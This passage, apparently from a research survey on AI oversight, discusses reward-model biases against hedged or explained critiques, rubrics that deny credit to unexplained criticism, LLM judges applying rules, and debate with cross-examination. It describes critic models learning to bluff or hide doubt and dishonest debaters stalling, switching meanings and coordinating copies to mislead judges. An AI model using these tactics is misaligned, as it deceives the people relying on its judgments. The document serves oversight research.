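Vagueness is different from hedging. "This misunderstands the study, which is far more nuanced" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "I'm not certain, but I think Table 2 gives a relative reduction" is specific but hedged. A reward model that favors confident wording could therefore score the first critic higher even after a developer has removed its preference for vagueness.

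An early sign of this problem came from human ratings, the kind of data reward models learn from. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Ratings of how assertive an answer sounded correlated at 0.68 with ratings of its overall quality. Better answers might simply sound more assertive, but the researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves and found that the paid annotators missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive.

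Later work found the bias in reward models themselves. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to answers, and every reward model it tested tended to rate answers higher when the attached confidence was high. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that reward models score plain statements above both emphatic and hedged ones, and give hedged ones negative scores. The bare charge against the drug claim is a plain statement, so it would avoid the penalties for emphasis and hedging.

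Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared plain answers ("The answer is...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, the top model chose a hedged correct answer over a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it chose the hedged one 0.7% of the time, although a hedge is more appropriate on a wrong answer.

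An honest critic may find a real problem in the drug study but not be sure of it. Admitting the doubt could lower its score more than leaving out the explanation would. Training would then teach the critic to stop admitting doubt, and the judge would lose useful information about how far to trust the criticism.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the hedging penalty without retraining the models. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, before it calculates the score. The researchers averaged the vectors of hedged answers and of direct answers, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction **p** that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each text's vector **h** that lies along this direction:

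**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

The average penalty for hedging was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model, and mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The same method failed for sycophancy, because the models also stopped agreeing with users who were right. Fein and colleagues didn't try it on vagueness. It might fail there too, since whether an answer is vague depends on the question, and vagueness has no marker as simple as "I'm not entirely sure" is for hedging.

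### How far newer models have improved

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for assertive wording. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked, made the lower-ranked answer more assertive and the higher-ranked one less assertive, and measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that flipped. The share was 21.6% for one of the reward models in the vagueness tests, and 7.0% and 6.3% for two models from the next generation of the same Skywork family.

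The model with the 6.3% figure is the same leaderboard-topping model that did so badly with hedged answers. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. Fein and colleagues put the hedge in front of a very short answer, where it made up much of the text. Zhou and colleagues rewrote full responses, which contain many other signs of quality. They also discarded rewritten pairs when a strong model no longer agreed with the original human preference, which may have removed some of the most persuasive rewrites. A critique of a sentence or two is closer in length to the short answers, so the worse result, from the hedging test, may be the better guide to how reward models would score critiques.

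Among general-purpose models acting as judges, assertive wording flipped 35.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The effect also depends on the judging instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more confident wording shifted verdicts toward the confident answer by 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary instructions, but by no more than 2 points under the instructions that limited the effect most. Stronger judges are also less swayed by filler. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a fixed string of generic text and measured a resulting bias of 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

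Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models trained not to favor long responses have overcorrected and now penalize length. One picked a correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time after a language model had padded it out. Explaining a claim of misunderstanding takes more words than just asserting it, so a reward model like this could score an explained claim below an unexplained one because it is longer.

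Rewarding specificity has risks too. Zhou and colleagues also added numbers and technical terms to the worse answer without improving it. This flipped 18.3% of the older Skywork model's correct verdicts and about 8% of its successors'. A developer who trains a reward model to penalize vague criticism should therefore check that it doesn't start to reward invented table numbers.

### From answers to critiques

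These experiments are only indirect evidence about how reward models score bare charges of misunderstanding. A bare charge contains little that anyone could check, like the vague answers, and expresses no doubt, like the confident ones. But the vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test were as long as the specific ones and touched on many aspects of the topic, which may be why they scored well. A nine-word charge about nuance doesn't look comprehensive, so a reward model could score a vague overview highly and still give a bare charge a low score.

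The experiments also compare two versions of the same answer, whereas a critic with nothing specific to say has to choose between making a bare charge and conceding that the proposer is right. A reward model might correctly score a substantiated charge above a bare one and still score the bare charge above a concession. It would then reward bluffing even though it didn't prefer vagueness to detail. Applying Bharadwaj and colleagues' training method unchanged to critiques wouldn't fix this, because the training pairs would teach the model that a bare charge is worse than a substantiated one, but not that it is worse than a concession.

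Researchers could test this with critiques that people have already rated, such as the 951 that Cooper and colleagues collected. As in the vagueness experiment, a language model could reduce each strong critique to an unexplained charge and then write a specific version again. Comparing the scores of the two versions would measure whether a reward model gives credit for an explanation. Researchers could also attach the same unexplained charges to texts without serious flaws and compare their scores with those of a plain concession, to measure whether the model rewards bluffing.

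## Scoring rules that give no credit for unexplained criticism

A developer can write down what earns a critique credit instead of relying on a reward model's overall score. Cooper and colleagues have written an unusually detailed rubric of this kind, and it gives almost no credit for unexplained complaints. They designed it for what they call conceptual questions, which have no answer key, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They assume that people who can't agree on the answer can often still agree on whether a particular argument is good. Raters therefore score one critique at a time against the text it attacks, which the researchers call the position. The writer of the position never replies, so there is no debate.

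### Multiplying strength by centrality

Each critique receives seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning, and dead weight is the share that contributes nothing. The sixth score is for whether the critique sticks to a single issue. Raters calculate the overall score by multiplying strength by centrality, then adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

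The product of centrality and strength estimates how much the critique should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader fully believes the position, and the critique attacks a claim that provides half of the position's support, so its centrality is 0.5. If the critique removes 60% of the reader's confidence in that claim, its strength is 0.6. The product is 0.3, so the reader should lose 30% of their confidence in the position.

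Multiplication also stops critics from earning credit just by choosing an important target. If a critic says that the proposer misunderstood the drug study, the centrality is 1 because the whole argument depends on the proposer's reading of that study. With a strength of zero, this charge would still earn 0.5 if raters averaged centrality and strength, but it earns nothing when they multiply them.

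Another reason to multiply centrality by strength is that raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a strong point about something minor or a weak point about something major. One position in the dataset favors approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking strategically. The critique is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally must still decide strategically whether to approve both. One rater gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products were 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

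### What counts as a reason

Besides generic complaints and talk of unnamed complexities, the rubric penalizes several other kinds of unexplained objections. If a position says that 10% of people isn't many, a critic who replies "Actually, 10% is quite a lot" should score low unless they explain why 10% is a lot in that context. Appeals to authority add no strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" earns zero as an objection to dualism. By the same rule, a critic who only tells the proposer to study biostatistics would earn nothing.

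A point also earns nothing if it is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position obviously knows it already. The rubric's example is a critic who says a policy could have other downsides but doesn't name any. Someone who recommends a policy for one advantage surely knows that policies can have downsides. But if the position had said people should adopt *every* policy with that advantage, the criticism would have some force, because the writer would seem to have overlooked the possibility of downsides. In the drug debate, "there may be side effects" is priced in, but a specific side effect found in the trial is not.

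To protect honest critics, one rule bases a criticism's strength on the reasons given, not on how confidently the critic states the conclusion. "Table 2 may give only a relative reduction" should therefore be rated as strong as the same point without "may" if the supporting reasons are the same. Many reward models would give the hedged version a lower score.

The table below applies the rubric to the three versions of the drug charge. The scores are examples made for this section, not ratings by Cooper and colleagues.

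| Score | "This misunderstands the study, which is far more nuanced" | "This misreads Table 2" | "Table 2 gives a relative reduction; deaths fell from 5% to 4%, so the claimed large benefit does not follow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Strength × centrality | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
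| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The substantiated charge gets a strength of 0.7 rather than 1 because the proposer can still argue that saving ten lives per thousand patients is a large benefit. The bare charge gets 0.5 for correctness because that is the rubric's default when a critique is too unclear to call true or false. Its overall score is zero, even though the proposer did misunderstand the study, because the rubric scores critiques on what they give the reader.

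The rubric is more lenient when a critic adds an unexplained charge to a good one. Extra material usually doesn't lower strength times centrality, even if it is wrong. If the drug critic gave the death rates and then added that the proposer had misunderstood much else, the product would stay at 0.7. Dead weight would rise, and the rater could lower the overall score somewhat. A perfect refutation might drop from 1 to 0.5, but only if the rest of the critique was unclear, rambling and full of errors. A critic with one solid point can therefore add a few unexplained charges without lowering the score much.

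### How closely raters agree

Cooper rated nearly all of the 951 critiques in the dataset, about half of which were written by language models. A short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. To test whether others would apply the rubric the same way, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. The group then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours and revised them.

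They measured disagreement with a weighted average of the gaps (Δ) between two sets of scores:

L = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(strength × centrality)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

If the human rater scores clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with a weight of 0.5, because the other scores mean little when nobody can tell what the critique claims. Suppose a model gives the unexplained charge about the drug 0.5 overall and 0.8 for clarity, where the table has 0 and 0.3. Both scores are off by 0.5, so L is 0.5.

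Before the discussion, raters differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.169. The later figures probably make the rubric look more reliable than it is, because people who argue for hours tend to converge and each rater's own scores are part of the final average. But the raters had instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed, and even their initial scores were closer to the average than GPT-5's.

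Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One concerned a proposal to relocate households so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critic objected that this ignores people's right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters couldn't agree on how far the proposal had already accounted for this objection, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. A rule that gives critics no credit for telling the proposer something obvious can be hard to apply, because people can disagree a good deal about what the proposer already knew.

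For models, Cooper and colleagues mainly report a ranking error, which compares two critiques of the same position. If the model ranks them in the opposite order from the human rater, the error is the difference between the human's overall scores. If the model ranks them equal, the error is half that difference. Ranking the bare drug charge above the substantiated one would therefore give an error of 0.7. GPT-5's average error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get about half the comparisons wrong, so getting every one wrong would give an average error of about 0.346, and GPT-5's error was roughly 23% of that maximum. Models did about equally well with and without extended reasoning.

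The prompt for this test described only the overall score and left out all the rules about unexplained criticism. The result therefore shows how far GPT-5 agreed with the raters without seeing those rules, not whether it could follow them. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives its models a condensed version of the rubric and has them rate 747 critiques on all seven scores. To measure the effect of the rules, researchers would also need the same models to rate the same critiques without the rubric.

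The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The main measure is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers expect even an ideal model to score only about 85. In August 2026, the best models were still well below that.

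### When the judge can finish the critic's thought

The rubric is hardest to apply when a critique is vague but points toward a good objection that the rater already knows. Suppose the drug critic writes, "The 20% figure isn't what it seems." A rater who understands clinical trials will immediately think of the difference between relative and absolute reductions. The critic may have meant that or nothing in particular.

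Cooper and colleagues found this especially difficult with critiques by language models, which sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then revealed a misunderstanding of it. A critic might write, "The 20% is only a relative figure, so the drug prevented fewer than 20% of the deaths." The first half sounds like the right objection. But a fall from 5% to 4% prevents exactly 20% of the deaths, so the second half shows that the critic misunderstands relative figures. Under the rubric, added text can lower a critique's strength if it changes the meaning of what came before. A critic who stopped after the first half would have scored better, which gives critics a reason to stay vague.

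A rater could instead weight each possible meaning by its probability. If there is a 40% chance that the critic meant the good objection, which would be worth 0.7, and otherwise meant nothing, the vague remark would score 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. That seems fair for a single remark by an honest critic, but it is too high for a training reward, because a critic could learn to write sentences that fit whatever objection the rater has in mind. A knowledgeable rater would also give the same sentence a higher score than an ignorant one would.

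It seems better to separate the verdict from the critic's reward. If a vague remark reminds the judge of the difference between relative and absolute reductions, the judge should check the death rates and take them into account, because ignoring a good objection that was badly expressed would make the verdict worse. But the critic should earn credit only for what a reader who didn't already know the objection could learn from the text. Such a reader would learn from "The 20% figure isn't what it seems" which number to check, but not what to check it for, so the remark deserves about as much credit as a located charge. "The 20% is relative, so look at how many patients were dying" deserves much more, although it gives no death rates.

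Under a related rule in the rubric, raters who already know an objection must not lower its score for being familiar, and should judge it as if they had never thought of it. The same attitude toward a vague critique would stop them from filling in the missing part. Cooper and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They suggest using positions that need longer critiques, because raters can read a simple, obvious point into a vague remark much more easily than a sophisticated point. Raters initially disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs, so the rubric hasn't settled how charitable they should be.

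### Reading ambiguous claims against the critic

The rubric treats vague positions differently from vague critiques. When a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings should score very low.

The substantiated drug charge could lose most of its credit under this rule. "A large benefit" might mean that the drug saves a large share of all patients, or that it prevents a large share of the deaths. A fall in the death rate from 5% to 4% saves only 1% of patients, which is a good objection to the first reading, but it prevents a fifth of the deaths, which fits the second. The 0.7 in the table is based on the first reading. If both readings are equally plausible, the critic deserves very little credit, even though the objection was fully explained.

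Suppose instead that the reading about all patients is 80% likely. The critique is worth 0.7 on that reading and perhaps 0.1 on the other, so its probability-weighted average is 0.58. The rubric gives the unfavorable reading more weight than its probability. If the rater gives it 40% instead of 20%, the score falls to 0.46.

The rule protects proposers from critics who pick the silliest reading of a text and refute that. This makes sense in a dataset, where the writer of the position can't explain what they meant. But in a debate, it gives the proposer an incentive to be ambiguous. A proposer who says "a large benefit" can wait for the critic's objection and then choose the meaning that survives it. A critic can respond by refuting both readings, as the rubric recommends, but this takes more words, and the number of words may be limited.

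The proposer can speak in a debate, so the judge could ask which meaning they intend before the critic objects. If there is no time for that, the judge could interpret each side's ambiguous statements using the plausible meaning that helps that side least. The proposer's "large benefit" would then be treated as a claim about all patients, and the critic's "far more nuanced" would not count as an objection. An innocent proposer would sometimes be penalized for loose wording, but could avoid this by adding a few clarifying words.

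### Subtracting points for vague suspicion

The lowest score in Cooper and colleagues' rubric is zero, so a critic loses no points by bluffing. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does subtract points. It has 850 questions on Chinese legal practice. In 60 of them, a client tells a confused or incomplete story, and the model has to ask questions that bring out the missing facts.

A question about a fact that decides the case, such as whether a particular loan contract bears a particular person's signature, earns 3 points. Questions about facts that affect liability or compensation earn 2 points, and questions about smaller details earn 1. A model loses 3 points each time it keeps stressing authenticity, or asking whether the client is hiding something, without pointing to a specific contradiction or gap.

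A model that vaguely suspects the client of hiding something is often right, because the legal experts who adapted these cases deliberately included contradictions and hidden evidence. It still loses the points, because the suspicion doesn't help to find the missing fact. This is harsher than a penalty for false charges, but reasonable here, since the model can nearly always turn its suspicion into a specific question. Asking "Did you sign the contract yourself?" takes no more effort than asking "Are you telling me everything?" A critic who senses an error in a clinical trial can't always make the suspicion that specific.

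The deduction for vague suspicion is capped at 6 points, so the third and later instances add no penalty. If a debate used the same scheme, a critic who had already made two unexplained charges could make more without losing further points. A developer could avoid this by removing the cap, or by having the judge ignore further charges once the critic reaches it.

Shi and colleagues use a language model to award the points, and the reliability of the scores depends heavily on the model. On the client interviews, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.86, but GPT-5.1's correlated at only 0.47. The comparison covered a sample of at least a tenth of the questions, which could mean as few as six interviews. It also doesn't show how well either model recognizes vague suspicion in particular, let alone in a debate, where the suspicion would be about an opponent's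 argument rather than a client's story.

### Whether model judges follow such rules

Scoring rules don't help if the judge can't apply them. Cooper and colleagues describe a failure involving an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes and makes no moral claim. Three human raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. A better critique was that calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs too, and the human raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques identify a premise and give a reason,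 so a rule against unexplained criticism would let both through, and the judge would still have to work out which reason is good.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* finds similar mistakes in a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of 58 critiques by language models that the human expert had rated at 0.1 or below, and to 10% of 42 critiques by people that the expert had rated that low. The difference may be partly an artifact, because Cooper and colleagues had selected some of the model-written critiques for having misled other judges.

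After training on the experts' ratings, the Qwen model gave none of these poor critiques a score of 0.9 or more. On reworded critiques, its ranking error also stayed below the untrained model's, so it had learned more than the original wording. On one split of the data, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 with longer training. These results are encouraging for developers who would rather train a judge on examples than write out every rule. But the critiques could be poor for many reasons, and the experiment doesn't show how the judge treats unexplained charges specifically.

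Other tests measure whether models can check one written requirement at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a research report or a record of an AI system's programming work, together with one requirement, and asked whether the output met it. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on outputs that meet the requirement and its accuracy on outputs that don't, so guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on programming. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

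So the best judges check clear requirements about as well as people do. But Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that called for subjective judgment or that annotators couldn't settle from the available evidence. They would probably have kept "Does the critic name a table?", but "Does the critic explain why the misreading changes the answer?" is less clear-cut.

The models mainly made two kinds of error, both of which would matter in a debate. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as enough, like a judge who treats "this misreads Table 2" as a full explanation. At other times they added their own requirements, like a judge who rejects the death rates because the critic didn't also give a page number. A stricter instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised one model's balanced accuracy on programming by 11.8 percentage points but lowered another's by 9.2, so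 developers would need to test the wording of a rule on the judge they plan to use.

Asking one question at a time also helps. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into a single request about programming work, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Cooper and colleagues' rubric asks for seven scores, so a developer who cares most about unexplained criticism should probably ask about the explanation separately. A majority vote over three to five repeated judgments also improved accuracy, but further votes added little.

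Borderline cases are much harder. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,452 judgments on which several strong models had disagreed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of about 56% on these, barely better than guessing, and GPT-5.1 reached 72%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 85%, but it was one of the two models that decided the correct labels, so its score is probably too high. People who checked a sample of labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85% of them, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

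A rule against crediting unexplained charges also requires a judge to hold back when it is inclined to decide. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restraint in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Judges compared two responses on five criteria, with instructions to declare no winner if each response was better on at least one and not to decide by the number of criteria won. Six models without extended reasoning had the correct verdict on each criterion, yet still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. Whenever a model picked the same response after the researchers swapped the order, that response had won more criteria.

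With reasoning switched on, models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But they had been given a list of which response won each criterion. When models had to work this out from real responses, GPT-6.1-sol wrongly picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open-weight model did so in 35 of 46. This suggests that current judges can reliably apply a rule such as "an unexplained charge earns zero" once they know that a charge is unexplained, but that recognizing such a charge in an actual debate is harder.

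A developer could therefore give the judge model only the recognition task, which is to copy out the critic's words on what the proposer misread, what the right reading is, and why it changes the answer. A simple program would withhold credit if any of these entries were empty. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which a fixed calculation turns the scores on each criterion into a verdict. The program would stop the judge from making exceptions for impressive-sounding critics, but it couldn't detect an invented explanation.

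None of these studies ran the same debates with and without a rule against unexplained charges. Elasky and colleagues came closest when they removed the instructions telling judges to demand a specific failing input, but they changed other instructions at the same time. A cleaner experiment would change only this rule, use questions with known answers, and report accuracy separately for debates in which the proposer is right and those in which the proposer is wrong. The rule could easily stop bluffs when the proposer is right but silence true warnings when the proposer is wrong, and a single average could hide both effects.

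## Debate rules that force a definite answer

A scoring rule can deny credit to a critic who says only that the proposer misunderstood the drug study, but the judge still won't know whether the proposer did. Debate rules can go further by letting the proposer question the critic and penalizing the critic for dodging the question. Researchers at OpenAI worked on such rules in 2019, after the people standing in for AI systems in their debates proved very good at avoiding questions.

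### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments, which aimed to learn how people without expertise can get correct answers from experts. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, for example, would reward lazy and wrong answers.

In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued over it before a judge who didn't. The honest debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate. They set the target this high so that honesty would have a clear, systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge.

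The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what the toys do but the debaters couldn't easily explain why, so they decided to avoid questions of that kind. The experiments therefore mostly left out cases where an honest debater is right but can't explain why.

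In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have online workers judge them. It later switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but even these debates didn't work reliably.

The dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or say that it wasn't specific enough to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what varying density meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then added a new question for the honest side. According to Barnes and colleagues, this debater was only stalling and trying to take control of the debate. But an honest debater who was confused might have written the same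 reply, so judges would find it hard to penalize. Judges also lost track of which questions the debaters had answered.

Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by setting the terms of the argument. They divided the problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, which left the honest debater attacking details. The team responded by having both sides write at the same time and requiring each to make its own case as well as attack the other's.

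### Why narrowing the debate exposed ambiguity

The team also tried to stop evasion by narrowing the debate one claim at a time, which they called recursion. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, so the judge only has to decide one small claim.

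Recursive debate already puts some pressure on a critic who claims a misunderstanding without explaining it. If the critic says "you have misunderstood the study" and the proposer disputes this, the next round can be about that claim, and the critic has to support it with further claims.

Someone has to choose which objection to pursue. In the 2019 rules, the dishonest debater chose, because the team wanted to be conservative. In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes described a different rule, in which either debater can choose but gives up a small part of their score to do so. Suppose each choice deducts 0.1 points and a win earns 1. An honest debater who needs three choices to reach a real mistake ends up with 0.7 points. A dishonest debater whose opponent made no mistake can lose 0.3 points on three choices, find nothing, and lose the debate as well.

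Recursion created a new problem because short claims are often ambiguous. Suppose the proposer says that the drug greatly lowers the risk of death, so most patients should take it. If the critic challenges the first claim, the proposer can say that "greatly" meant the 20% relative reduction, which is real. If the critic challenges the conclusion, the proposer can argue as if the drug would save 20 in every 100 patients. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the judge mainly looks at one step and may never notice the switch. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

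A simple rule that the ambiguous debater loses would also punish honest debaters, because they are ambiguous too. They have only 250 characters, and the judge often doesn't know the concepts they need. In the physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice with its air bubble. It could also mean the volume of ice under water or the larger volume of water that the ice pushes aside by its weight. The choice of reading could change whether a statement was true. An honest debater could try to explain that the opponent had used the phrase in two ways, but judges found this hard to follow, and it didn't work reliably.

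### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy dates from just after the opponent wrote the claim, so it can't use later arguments to pick the most convenient meaning. The question and the answer can each have up to 200 characters. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This is possible with language models because a developer can easily save and restore their state, which can't be done with human debaters.

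Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. When the honest debater objects, the dishonest one claims that five of the nine are no greater than 10, though only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend the five, the dishonest debater claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, which leaves 2, 3 and 5 as the other three.

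This argument works only if "between" changes meaning. If 5 counts as between 5 and 10, that range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If 5 doesn't count, the two ranges no longer overlap, but the second contains only one prime.

The honest debater therefore asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using "<", ">" and "=". The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can object that only one prime lies in that range, which the judge can confirm by checking five numbers. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected that they don't add up to five different primes.

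The iceberg example works the same way but is harder to judge. The dishonest debater argues that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.

If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater can accept that the ice displaces more water than before. But the air used to take up some of that space, so the total displacement may not have increased, and the argument doesn't show that any water spills.

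If the copy says "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air is then part of the iceberg and escapes instead of sinking.

The copy may also refuse to answer, or say that neither option is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the complaint or, if that fails, show the judge the refusal as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues only hope that this will work. They also tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which should help because a judge who catches one side being misleading can then decide against it without weighing everything else.

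A debater who won't say whether a claim is true, perhaps because "the claim is framed in the wrong way", also shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. If they try, the opponent can show the judge the earlier refusal. This seems fair to someone who honestly thinks a question is confused, since they lose the use of one claim but not necessarily the debate.

The same rule would work well against the drug critic's nine-word charge. The proposer could ask a copy of the critic, saved just after it made the charge, "Which figure did I misread, and what is the right reading?" If the copy won't answer, the critic could no longer rely on the charge. If the copy names Table 2, the critic couldn't switch to another table after the proposer has explained Table 2.

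Asking several copies of a critic the same question might also reveal bluffing, if they name different errors. Suppose a critic names Table 2 in 90% of its answers and a different table in the rest. If ten copies were asked separately, both answers would appear about 65% of the time. But a bluffing model could invent the same plausible error in every copy. Its answers would then be consistent but false, although the proposer would at least know what to refute.

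Repeated questions can also make an honest debater look inconsistent. A debater who makes a mistake in 2% of answers has about an 18% chance of making at least one in ten answers, and the opponent can show the judge only the mistake. A judge who saw all ten answers could tell an occasional mistake from a changing story, but would have more to read.

Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. This is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that judges reach the right answer more than 90% of the time.

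### What the complexity result assumes

There is also a mathematical argument for cross-examination. In the formal model of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge is a fast algorithm. With perfect play, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Debate without cross-examination can't go further, because a computer with about as much memory as the transcript takes up could try every possible debate and work out who wins.

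Cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. If the answer to a NEXP problem is yes, there is a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof can be exponentially long, which is too long for the judge to read in full. NEXP contains every problem in PSPACE and, most experts believe, many more.

Suppose a computation of about a million steps ends in the wrong result. The honest debater asks for the state halfway through and challenges whichever half contains the mistake. After 20 halvings, the two sides disagree about only a single step. This works if each state is short enough to write down. If the states are too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can describe the middle state vaguely and change its details depending on which half the honest debater challenges.

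With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for one digit of any state. The copies don't know which half is in dispute, so they can't tailor their answers to it. If they usually give the same answer for each digit, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the whole computation in advance. If it later changes an answer, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

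The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that the honest one knows how the other's copies will answer, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Real debaters can't solve every hard problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the first assumption leaves open whether actual models could follow these strategies, and whether limited computing power favors the dishonest side. Its protocols require the honest side to do only a feasible amount of computation, even against an unlimited opponent, but the debaters must still be able to write out reasoning that a careful person could have checked. Cross-examination doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

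Some recent theory uses the name for a simpler procedure. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation. The other must accept the computation or point to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit with *s* logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

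The second debater in this game has to name a step, so a bare charge of misunderstanding isn't a legal move. Naming the step is enough, because the judge can check one gate without help. Similarly, "This misreads Table 2" would be enough for a judge who could spot the error by looking at the table, but a judge who doesn't know the difference between relative and absolute reductions would need the full explanation.

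### How debaters could abuse cross-examination

Cross-examination rewards the dishonest debater when its copies give matching answers that the opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If teammates can work out that they should both play paper, their opponents can work it out too and play scissors. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that both teams would stick to, so training might produce unstable or odd behavior.

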